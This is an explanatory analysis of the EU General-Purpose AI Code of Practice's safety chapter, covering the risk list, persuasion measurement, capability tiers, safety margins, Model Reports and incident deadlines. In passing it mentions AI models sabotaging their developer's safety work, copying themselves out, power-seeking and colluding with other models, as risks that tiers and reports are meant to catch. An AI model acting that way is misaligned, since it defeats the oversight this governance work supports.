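If the signatory identifies the bias as a systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop scenarios, which are accounts of how the harm might come about. In one scenario, the model could give an applicant a low rating because of their dialect, and the recruitment software could then reject the application before the employer sees it. The March 2025 draft required at least one scenario for each risk, with its pathways to harm and its sources. The final text requires only an "appropriate" number and level of detail. The signatory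 then analyses the risk and sets its acceptance criteria. For this bias, it could cap the difference in ratings between applications that are identical except for dialect.

If the signatory doesn't identify the bias as a systemic risk, it can still be a source of another risk. So can unreliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate" (make things up). Appendix 1.3 lists all three among a model's propensities, alongside power-seeking and collusion with other models. A model that invents sensor readings could cause a major accident at a power station, and a signatory should analyse that possibility. The chapter doesn't cover the same model inventing a quotation in a school essay. Unreliability can also reduce a specified risk, since a model that often gets laboratory steps wrong is less useful to someone making a weapon.

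### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The compulsory list used to be longer. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed "selected" risks that signatories would commit to treating as systemic, including large-scale discrimination. In an information box in the same draft, the AI Office wrote that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they signed. It suggested that the list might ultimately belong in the Office's own guidelines.

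The chairs asked for views on whether discrimination should stay among the listed risks. A group of model providers answered in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which was marked confidential but later appeared in the German parliament's lobbying register. They wanted it removed from the list because it was not specific to high-impact capabilities, depended on how companies deployed a model, and was hard to measure in the model itself. They also welcomed the earlier removal of misinformation and "homogenization of knowledge".

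In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration", as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* pointed out. They explained in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had narrowed the compulsory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. The first reason matches the providers' argument, although the drafters could have reached it from the Act alone.

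Critics reacted quickly. Euronews quoted Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, who said that dealing with the most serious rights risks "would remain optional". Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that this was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), signatories including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's charity 5Rights also objected that outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider itself had selected.

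Others thought the list was still too long. Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four risks and warned that the list would shut out smaller developers. Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* objected to having harmful manipulation on the compulsory list, repeating almost word for word what the group of providers had written about discrimination. Microsoft sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

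The four compulsory risks survived both campaigns. The final text changed how signatories deal with the rest:

- The third draft's list of risks for "potential consideration" became a list that signatories "will draw upon", as the starting point of a structured process.
- Public mental health, economic security and concentration of power joined the examples.
- A capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" joined the possible sources of risk.
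- Tiers, which the third draft had made optional outside the compulsory list, became the default for every identified risk.

So the critics won a requirement that providers look for rights risks, but providers don't have to find any, because the specificity condition also remains and is now labelled "essential".

### Does the selection narrow the Act?

CDT's main legal complaint is that the drafters applied the capability test twice. A model must be among the most advanced to be covered, and even then a risk counts only if it is specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT thinks the second test excludes harms that the legislators plainly had in mind. Recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination, and the serious incidents that providers must report under Article 55 include infringements of fundamental-rights law. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own rules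 if technical standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, so CDT finds it odd that a code could fail to do so.

The chairs and vice-chairs replied, in effect, in their July 2025 statement. They called specificity to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the Act's definition. The definition in Article 3(65) has three parts:

1. the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
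2. it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society;
3. it can propagate at scale across the value chain.

The second part of the definition lists fundamental rights among the reasons an impact may be significant. Nothing in the wording suggests that a serious effect on rights removes the need to meet the first part, so the drafters have the better reading on this point. A recital cannot remove a condition from the definition, and what members of parliament said a year later about their intentions probably carries little weight. The duty to report incidents doesn't settle the matter either, since a provider can be required to report a harm it had no duty to predict.

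The joint letter argues from the words "due to their reach" that a risk can be systemic because a model is widely used. But reach is also in the second part of the definition. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model partly because of its impact, which brings the model under the Act without changing what counts as a systemic risk.

The drafters' position is weaker on the meaning of "specific". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by reference to those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a risk is specific to such capabilities only if weaker models don't pose it. That reading could exclude even risks on the compulsory list. If an ordinary model in 2028 can give the same help with a pathogen as the best model of 2026, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models. It would then stop counting as systemic just as it became common, which few people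 would want.

On a looser reading, a risk is specific if advanced capabilities create it or make it materially worse. This fits CBRN and cyber offence, which weaker models can also assist to some extent. The drafters made those two risks specific partly by referring to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks and "significantly" lower barriers. They could have described discrimination in the same way. Crude stereotypes are common in small models, but covertly inferring someone's ethnicity from their prose and acting on it across thousands of decisions may take a more capable model. Whether discrimination passes the test therefore depends on how narrowly the provider defines the risk under Measure 2.1.

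Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, read the Act much as the drafters do but conclude that the Act is wrong. They point out that finance researchers have long looked for systemic risk in the connections between institutions, such as when one bank's failure brings down other banks. They would judge an AI risk by the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it is reversible, and how it cascades through connected systems. By those criteria, a biased model used in hiring, lending and content moderation could be a systemic risk even if it were two generations old. Their objection to the result is stronger than CDT's, but it is weaker as a criticism of the Code because the drafters could not rewrite Article 3.

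The drafters also justified the change by saying that existing laws cover these risks better, an argument that doesn't depend on the definition. CDT answers it law by law. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights. Data-protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do cover recruitment software, but its maker must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the software's design or by providing technical information.

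CDT slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that those rules don't cover bias that comes from the underlying model. The software company can test its product on matched applications, and choosing a different model is arguably a design decision. But it can't retrain a model it doesn't own, and may know little about the training data. The model's provider is better placed to find the cause, and can correct it once for every product built on the model.

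### Can manipulation have a measurable tier?

Of the four specified risks, harmful manipulation is closest to the rights concerns the drafters left off the list. Its definition mentions damage to democratic processes and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. Manipulation is also the risk companies most doubt they can measure. In its paper, Microsoft argued that manipulation depends on the product built around a model, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The final text still requires tiers that are measurable and based mainly on capability.

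Researchers can measure persuasion. In the usual experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a model that argues for one side, and rate their agreement again. A control group has a conversation about something else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments of this kind with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A tier could be a number from such a trial, such as a shift of ten points on a 100-point scale.

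The cost depends on how fine the distinction is. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 100 people per group, and detecting a two-point difference takes about 2,500. A company can therefore check with a fairly small study whether a model is far more persuasive than its predecessor, but it would need thousands of participants to notice a small step towards the next tier.

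Deciding which version of the model to test is harder. Hackenburg and colleagues found that additional training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to the prompt by up to 27%. Model size and personalisation mattered less. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found a larger effect from personalisation. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent in an online debate, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over human debaters. A signatory that tests only its default assistant could underestimate by several points how persuasive a political campaign could make the model.

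Persuasion is also not the same as harmful manipulation. A model that changes someone's mind about vaccines scores well on persuasion whether it uses accurate evidence or lies. Measuring accuracy is one way to separate the two. Worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A tier could combine the two measurements by counting a shift in belief only when false claims helped to produce it, but this would miss manipulation that uses true statements selectively.

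A Google DeepMind team tried to measure manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with about 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. The results also differed between countries and between topics such as finance and health. These differences support part of Microsoft's objection, because a single score for a model would hide them. But measurement is still possible, since a company could set a tier for each of a few high-stakes settings and act on the worst result.

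Companies treat this risk differently. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and chose to handle it through usage rules and monitoring. That September, Google DeepMind added a capability level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. This is recognisably a tier, but the phrase contains no number. OpenAI and Google have both signed the chapter, so both now need measurable tiers for this risk. A Framework published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists harmful manipulation beside the other three as a primary risk category, which shows the chapter's influence on such documents.

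The Commission and the signatories are still working out what the requirement means in practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that they discussed manipulation scenarios at the third meeting of their Signatory Taskforce. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that they also discussed how companies should forecast when a model will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. If a model's ability to manipulate depends more on training methods and prompts than on size, such a forecast is hard to make from compute alone.

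Persuasion can be given a measurable tier, and so can harmful manipulation if the regulator accepts a proxy. No one can ethically run an experiment to test whether a model could swing an election, so a company has to estimate the effect on a population from shifts in survey answers. That estimate depends on how many people the model reaches and whether the effect lasts, as well as on what the model can do.

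The persuasion research also makes the drafters' selection harder to defend. If a small model with the right training can be highly persuasive, manipulation is not clearly more "specific" to frontier models than discrimination is. Measure 2.1 does not apply the specificity test to manipulation, though, because manipulation is already on the compulsory list.

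## How is a risk judged acceptable?

Neither the Act nor the chapter sets a numerical limit on acceptable systemic risk. Under Commitment 4, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them in its Framework, and may proceed with a model only if the model meets them.

The signatory works out how the harm could happen, estimates its probability and severity, compares the AI model with its tiers, adds a safety margin, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats these steps.

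### From a scenario to an estimate

Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model each risk, starting from the scenarios they have already developed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies writing a Framework under the chapter, includes a scenario in which an AI system explores a power grid's networks, finds weaknesses in the equipment that runs the grid and attacks several substations at once. Large population centres lose power for more than a week. To model this risk, a company would judge how much its AI model helps with each step, who might try it and what could stop them.

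Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 groups a year attempt such an attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.4% chance with it. The expected rate of successful attacks rises from one every 20 years to one every five. If each attack does €1 billion of damage, the model adds €150 million a year in expected damage.

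The arithmetic is easy, but hardly anyone knows the inputs. Attacks on this scale are rare, so there are few past cases to count, and tests of the model don't measure how many groups will attempt one. METR warns that benchmark scores don't clearly map to real-world harm. Measure 3.4 therefore allows estimates in words as well as numbers. A company can give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or it can call the risk "moderate". Its method must still be at least state of the art, which may not be a demanding standard in a field this young.

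### Three conditions on a tier

Measure 4.1, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, sets three conditions for risk tiers:

- the signatory defines them in terms of model capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics
- they are measurable
- they include at least one tier that the model has not reached

A company can measure a model's capabilities before release, but not the number of future attackers. However, the same capability can lead to very different amounts of harm. A model that is good at hacking does less damage if power companies have fixed their software, and more if anyone can download the model. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, suggested after a workshop that tiers could classify systems by expected harm. That would be closer to the Act's focus, but a company would have to place its model in a tier using guesses like the ones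 above. Under the chapter, a company can measure capability instead, but it must then justify the link between capability and harm in its Framework.

A company must always have at least one tier that its model has not reached, so if the model reaches the top tier, the company has to define a higher one.

A model that reaches a tier may still pose an acceptable risk if the safeguards linked to that tier are sufficient. The decision must take into account everything the company learned when it identified and analysed the risk, so a model below a tier doesn't pass automatically. For example, a low test score would be a poor reason to go ahead if criminals had already used a similar model in a serious attack.

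Signatories must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, since small risks add up. If a company accepted a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of four independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 3.9%. The chapter doesn't prescribe a way to combine risks. METR lists a few possibilities, including a cap on the yearly probability of a particular disaster. Its example, from another framework, sets the limit at a 10% chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which seems very high.

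### What tiers look like in practice

METR's template, as updated in November 2025, measures cyber capability by the length of task a model can handle. A company would find out how long hacking challenges take a median human expert, then test whether the model can solve challenges of a given length with a 50% success rate. The table summarizes the template's two cyber tiers.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
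|---|---|---|
| Capability | Solves 8-hour challenges with 50% reliability | Solves 40-hour challenges with 50% reliability |
| Before development begins | Protection that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the model | Protection against sophisticated state attackers and against the model copying itself out; warning to government cybersecurity agencies |
| Before internal use | No further safeguards listed | Full cyber capabilities only for highly vetted teams, in isolated environments, with all use logged |
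| Before release | Identity checks for advanced cyber features, monitoring, refusals and filters | Access to risky features only for highly vetted users, real-time monitoring, usage limits, and a presumption against publishing the weights |

This tier is concrete in the chapter's sense, because two evaluators with the same tasks should largely agree on whether a model has reached it, and a reader can see what the company would then have to do. A company whose best model could already handle 40-hour challenges would need a third tier.

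The template is less exact about other risks. Its CBRN tier covers models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. METR presumes that a model has reached this tier if it does as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had decided, as a precaution, that each might have reached a similar threshold. A company can compare its model with these three, but the tier's boundary then depends on three precautionary judgements rather than on evidence that such a model can help someone build a weapon.

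For loss of control, one tier begins when a model can do machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours, again with 50% reliability, or can more than double the speed of researchers' work. Another tier covers a model that could sabotage its developer's safety work. METR describes this tier by outcomes and gives no score. In the August version, the tier for harmful manipulation is blank.

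METR doesn't present any of this as a recommendation. It says that the safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers, and that it does not believe the template as a whole is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework that OpenAI uses under the chapter, has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, the company described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The cyber tiers are:

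1. The model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack.
2. It gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
3. With tools, and without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal.

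OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable. The summary gives examples of what a model in each tier can do, but no number of tasks or success rate. OpenAI reports that it sets levels of test performance in advance to indicate when a model may have reached a tier. The summary omits those levels, so an outsider can't tell how much uplift counts as "substantial". The AI Office receives the full Framework and may be able to tell.

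Two other omissions matter more. Unlike METR's template, the summary's sections on tiers and safety mitigations don't match particular safeguards to particular tiers. The summary also has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and still thinks monitoring may work better than tests before release. The Code requires tiers for this risk, so unless the full Framework contains a measurable one, OpenAI has not met Measure 4.1 for it.

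### Forecasting the next tier

Some of METR's safeguards are due before development begins, when there is no model to test. If a company learns only at the end of training that its model has passed a tier, it is too late to protect the model during training.

For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template has blanks for the probability of passing the tier within a given number of months, and for 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates. The 50th percentile is the date by which the company thinks it is as likely as not to have passed the tier.

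A company may have little warning before its models move from one of METR's cyber tiers to the next. Going from 8-hour to 40-hour challenges is a fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings. If the length of challenge the models can handle doubles every six months, they will make that move in about 14 months. If it doubles every four months, they will take about nine. Building protection against state attackers could easily take longer.

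A company has some reason to forecast a late date, because an early one creates pressure to spend money on safeguards. Measure 4.2 adds to that pressure by requiring a signatory to act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. According to CADE, participants at the Signatory Taskforce's third meeting considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast that they could update regularly. The chapter allows companies to draw on such pooled forecasts. The AI Office could compare an unusually late estimate with the pooled forecast, but an industry average may be a poor guide for the company furthest ahead.

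### How the safety margin decides a case

When a signatory compares a test score with a tier, it must add a safety margin. The margin has to account for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the assessment underestimated the model, and that people will get around the safeguards. It must be "appropriate" for the risk, but the chapter gives no minimum or formula.

The following example is invented. A company's cyber tier starts at 20% success on a set of 100 hacking tasks, and its new model solves 12 of them. If the tasks are a fair sample of a larger class, the 95% interval for the model's success rate p on n tasks is roughly:

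p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 12% on 100 tasks gives an interval of 12 ± 6.4 percentage points, or about 6% to 18%. The whole interval is below 20%, so the model appears to be below the tier.

But the interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were included in the test. It doesn't account for poor elicitation, where testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. Suppose better elicitation would raise the score by half, to 18%. The interval would then run from about 10 to 26%, and the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the tier.

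The table shows the same result with different margins. The elicitation allowances are relative, so a 10% allowance raises a score of 12% to 13.2%.

| Safety margin | Figure to compare with 20% | Can the company exclude the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | Yes |
| Sampling error only | 18.4% | Yes |
| Sampling error and a 10% allowance for elicitation | 19.8% | Yes, just |
| Sampling error and a 15% allowance | 20.6% | No |
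| Sampling error and a 50% allowance | 25.5% | No |

The result changes at an allowance of about 11%, and the company chooses the allowance. The test can't show which row is right. The company would need other evidence, such as how much its earlier models improved after their assessments, and the chapter lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider. More tasks would also help by narrowing the interval, but with a score of 18%, the company would need about 1,400 to get the upper end below 20%.

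OpenAI describes its margin as a rule of thumb. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Under this cautious rule, the invented model would count as having reached the tier if the company used the 50% allowance, but not if it used the 10% allowance, because the company would then believe it had ruled the tier out.

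### Going ahead or holding back

Suppose the company uses the larger allowance and treats the model as having reached the tier. Its Framework links that tier to identity checks for advanced cyber features and to monitoring for misuse. If both are in place and the company can justify concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable, it can release the model.

If the provider can't judge the risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. The model may score the same on the hacking tasks in the new round, but the safeguards should reduce how much of that ability a malicious user can access.

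The margin applies to safeguards too. If a filter stopped 99% of harmful requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A company that treated the filter as 99% protection would greatly underestimate the risk from someone who keeps trying.

The rule covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, so a signatory might have to stop in the middle of a training run. OpenAI applies its decision to continued development and, in some cases, to internal use. A signatory must also state in its Framework whether outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision, and it can comply by writing that they do not.

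### Should companies set their own limits?

The main objection to Commitment 4 is that the companies it is meant to restrain decide how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and in Martino Lena's view they don't have to disclose these as decisions. That is a little too strong for signatories, who must justify their criteria in the Framework and their margins in the Model Report, although they still make these choices themselves.

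A competitor of the invented company could start its cyber tier at 40% on the same tasks. A model that scored 30% would need safeguards at the invented company but not at the competitor, and both companies could be following the chapter if they had reasonable justifications. In practice, the AI Office would struggle to make this comparison because companies use different tests. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes the results hard to compare.

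Limits expressed in words leave even more room for judgment. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Those figures set how severe an event must be to count. A limit on risk also needs a maximum probability, above which OpenAI would hold a model back, and the definition doesn't include one.

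Letting companies set their own risk limits may have been the best option available. A common limit would have required agreed tests and an agreed view of how scores relate to harm, and the field had neither in 2025. A badly chosen limit in the chapter could also have lasted for years, whereas companies can correct their own.

The best reply to the objection comes from CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. It accepts that providers choose the level of risk, but argues that because they must define their criteria beforehand, they can't flexibly adjust their tolerance as a deployment decision approaches. A company with an expensive finished model and a launch date has a strong motive to decide that 26% is fine. A year earlier, it doesn't know which side of the line the model will fall on. AIGI similarly argues that defining "unacceptable" forces people to decide how much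 risk they will take. A company that hasn't defined it can release one model after another without ever making that decision.

This reply is convincing when a tier is defined by a number, because the company would have to change the number to approve a model that reached it, and the AI Office could see the change. It is much less convincing for a tier like "substantial capability uplift", because a company could conclude after testing that the uplift was real but not substantial, without changing the Framework. OpenAI describes its determination as partly "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Judgement can make a decision stricter as well as looser, and no single test should be trusted blindly, but relying on judgement also restores some of the flexibility that fixed criteria should remove.

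The safety margin has a similar weakness. The company must explain in its Framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the chapter doesn't clearly require it to fix the size of the margin there. The details go in the Model Report, which the company writes for a particular model and can finish after seeing the scores. In the invented example, the company could reduce its elicitation allowance from 15% to 10% and reach a different decision about whether the risk is acceptable, without changing the tier.

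Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible while leaving companies free to set their own limits. If each company had to state its elicitation allowance in a standard form, the AI Office could at least ask why one company used 10% and another 50%.

### Can a company change its Framework?

Signatories may update their Frameworks, and often must. Under Measure 1.3, they must keep the Framework at least state of the art. They must assess it every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think that the Framework or their adherence to it has been or will be seriously undermined. Tiers can change within months, so a Framework that nobody could update would soon be useless. METR's template, for example, had one cyber tier in August 2025 and two by November.

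The measure doesn't limit updates to stricter ones, however, and it doesn't require the AI Office to approve them. The invented company could raise the start of its tier from 20% to 30%, arguing that its tasks had turned out to be easier than real attacks. That might well be true, but the company might also have come up with this reason only after the model failed.

The chapter makes such a change harder to hide. The company must keep a changelog that describes how and why it updated the Framework, with a version number and date, and must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the update. If the evidence about easy tasks appeared a week after a bad test result, an official could notice the timing and ask the company to explain it. The new tier also has to meet the same standard as the old one, so the company must justify how using it ensures that the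 risk is acceptable.

The timing rules offer less protection. A company must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, but Measure 1.3 contains no waiting period for updates. On a literal reading, a company could confirm a looser tier on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and show the AI Office the new text the following Monday. The AI Office could reply that the two-week rule applies to whichever version the company relies on. The chapter's recitals support that reading, because they require signatories to interpret the measures in light of the aim to assess and reduce systemic risk.

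So providers can adjust their tolerance, but they have to give the regulator a dated explanation. CSET's claim that they can't adjust it is too strong. The public may never see the explanation, because signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks only under limited conditions, as CSET complains.

A company can also write the exception into its Framework from the start, with a "marginal-risk" clause that lets it change its safety approach if competitors release increasingly capable models that may be unsafe. The argument for such a clause is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, holding back one more model adds little safety. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a meeting with signatories on 17 July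 2026, the AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

The baseline in a tier's definition can cause the same loosening without any clause. OpenAI's second CBRN tier measures the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release can't make OpenAI's model look less dangerous. Its lowest cyber tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources" but doesn't specify a date for those resources. As other companies release models that are better at hacking, that tier could cover increasingly capable models without any change to OpenAI's Framework.

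## What must be done and documented over a model's life?

The acceptance decision comes in the middle of a process that starts before training and requires records to be kept for ten years after release. Most steps have deadlines, and many of these are the same for weak and dangerous models.

### A timeline for one model

Suppose a company decides on Monday 4 January 2027 to train its first covered model using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and plans to put it on the EU market on 1 September. The deadlines in this example come from Article 52 and the chapter's official text in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

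| Latest date | What the company does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| 15 February 2027 | Confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 February 2027 | Gives the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Five business days after confirming it |
| During training | Runs interim tests | At trigger points that the company has chosen |
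| Before 1 September 2027 | Completes a full risk assessment and decides whether to proceed | Before release |
| 1 September 2027 | Releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 22 September 2027 | Sends the full Model Report, if it sent only an interim one at release | Up to 15 business days' delay |
| 1 March 2028 | Updates the Model Report | At least every six months for its most capable models |
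| 1 September 2028 | Assesses its Framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is cause |
| 1 September 2037 | May discard its technical documentation | Ten years after release |

The company must meet both Framework deadlines. If it notifies the Commission before training, the four-week limit usually falls several months before the two-week limit. The two-week limit matters when a company notifies shortly before release. For example, a firm that heavily modifies someone else's model and releases it three weeks after notifying has only one week after notifying to confirm a Framework. A Framework is "confirmed" once it has every approval the company's own rules require.

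Besides the tiers, safeguards and forecasts, the Framework must describe in general terms how the company assesses and reduces risk, who is responsible for this work, and how the company will update the document. It must also state and justify the trigger points for interim tests.

A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it has. The invented company might test its model each time the training compute doubles, at 5 × 10^24, 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. These tests can be quick and automated, and don't have to meet the standards of rigour required before release. If the results are worrying, the company must look more closely or run a full assessment. Otherwise, a full assessment is compulsory only before release, so a model could go through months of training and internal use with only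 quick tests.

The full assessment takes longer. The chapter suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A company that finishes training four weeks before its launch date would have no time for a second round of evaluation if the first went badly.

The company may hand over the Model Report on the day of release, so the AI Office has no guaranteed time to read it before then. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding, but it need not include the test results. Customers could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence behind those reasons.

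After release, the company must update the Model Report within a reasonable time if it has grounds to believe something has materially undermined the report's justification. If the cause is a deliberate change by the company, such as giving the model new tools, the company must finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers.

The six-month updates apply only to a company's most capable models. The company can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. A company that releases a stronger model every few months may never have to make a scheduled update on its older ones, even if most of its customers still use them.

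In the yearly Framework assessment, the company checks whether the Framework suits its plans for the next 12 months and whether it has followed the Framework. It must record each departure, with the reason, and plan how to prevent more. That record would interest a regulator, but Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the AI Office only the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office would have to ask for the assessment.

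The ten-year rule covers descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. The company must keep incident records for at least five years. It must also keep track of its key decisions about risk, but the chapter sets no clear retention period for those.

### What goes into the Model Report

The most important part of the Model Report is the company's explanation of why it went ahead with the model. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state its safety margins, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

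It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. Suppose a company accepts a cyber risk because its model scores below a tier and runs only on the company's own servers. The company might list a leak of the parameters, or a new technique that raises scores on hacking tasks. If either happened, it would have grounds to update the report and would need to repeat the full assessment. Listing specific events commits the company to act on them, which a vague condition such as "if the risk changes significantly" would not do, because the company could decide after each event whether it counts.

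In the report, the company must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. It must also compare the risks when its safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's capabilities are fully elicited.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An official can use these to check whether a low score reflects the model's actual ability. For example, the model may have failed a hacking task because it couldn't find the flaw, or because a broken tool stopped it from trying.

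Five samples are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If a fault affects a share f of the attempts, the chance that at least one of n random samples shows it is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Five random samples have a 97% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects half of all attempts. For a fault that affects one attempt in ten, the chance is 41%, and raising it to 90% would take 22 samples. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but an official who saw nothing wrong in the first five might not think to. The company must also include any attempt that materially informs its understanding of a risk, even if it was not in the random sample.

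The report must also describe the model itself, including how the company developed it, how people use it, and whether it helps to build or oversee other models. The company must specify how it intends the model to behave: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a user writes anything). The company must also describe its safety and security measures, explain the limitations of the safety measures, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows.

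Finally, the company must describe in the report, in general terms, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It must say how future versions may differ in capability and behaviour, and which new safeguards it intends to add. It must also report developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. If several leading companies report this honestly, the AI Office will have a broader view of frontier development than any one of them.

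### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires a signatory to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or the model copying itself out | 5 days |
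| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines probably reflect how quickly a harm can spread more than how grave it is, since a failing power grid must be reported sooner than a death. They run from the day the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A company could delay that day by not looking for incidents, so the chapter requires it to check sources such as media and police reports, social media and incident databases. The company must also tell customers and others about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

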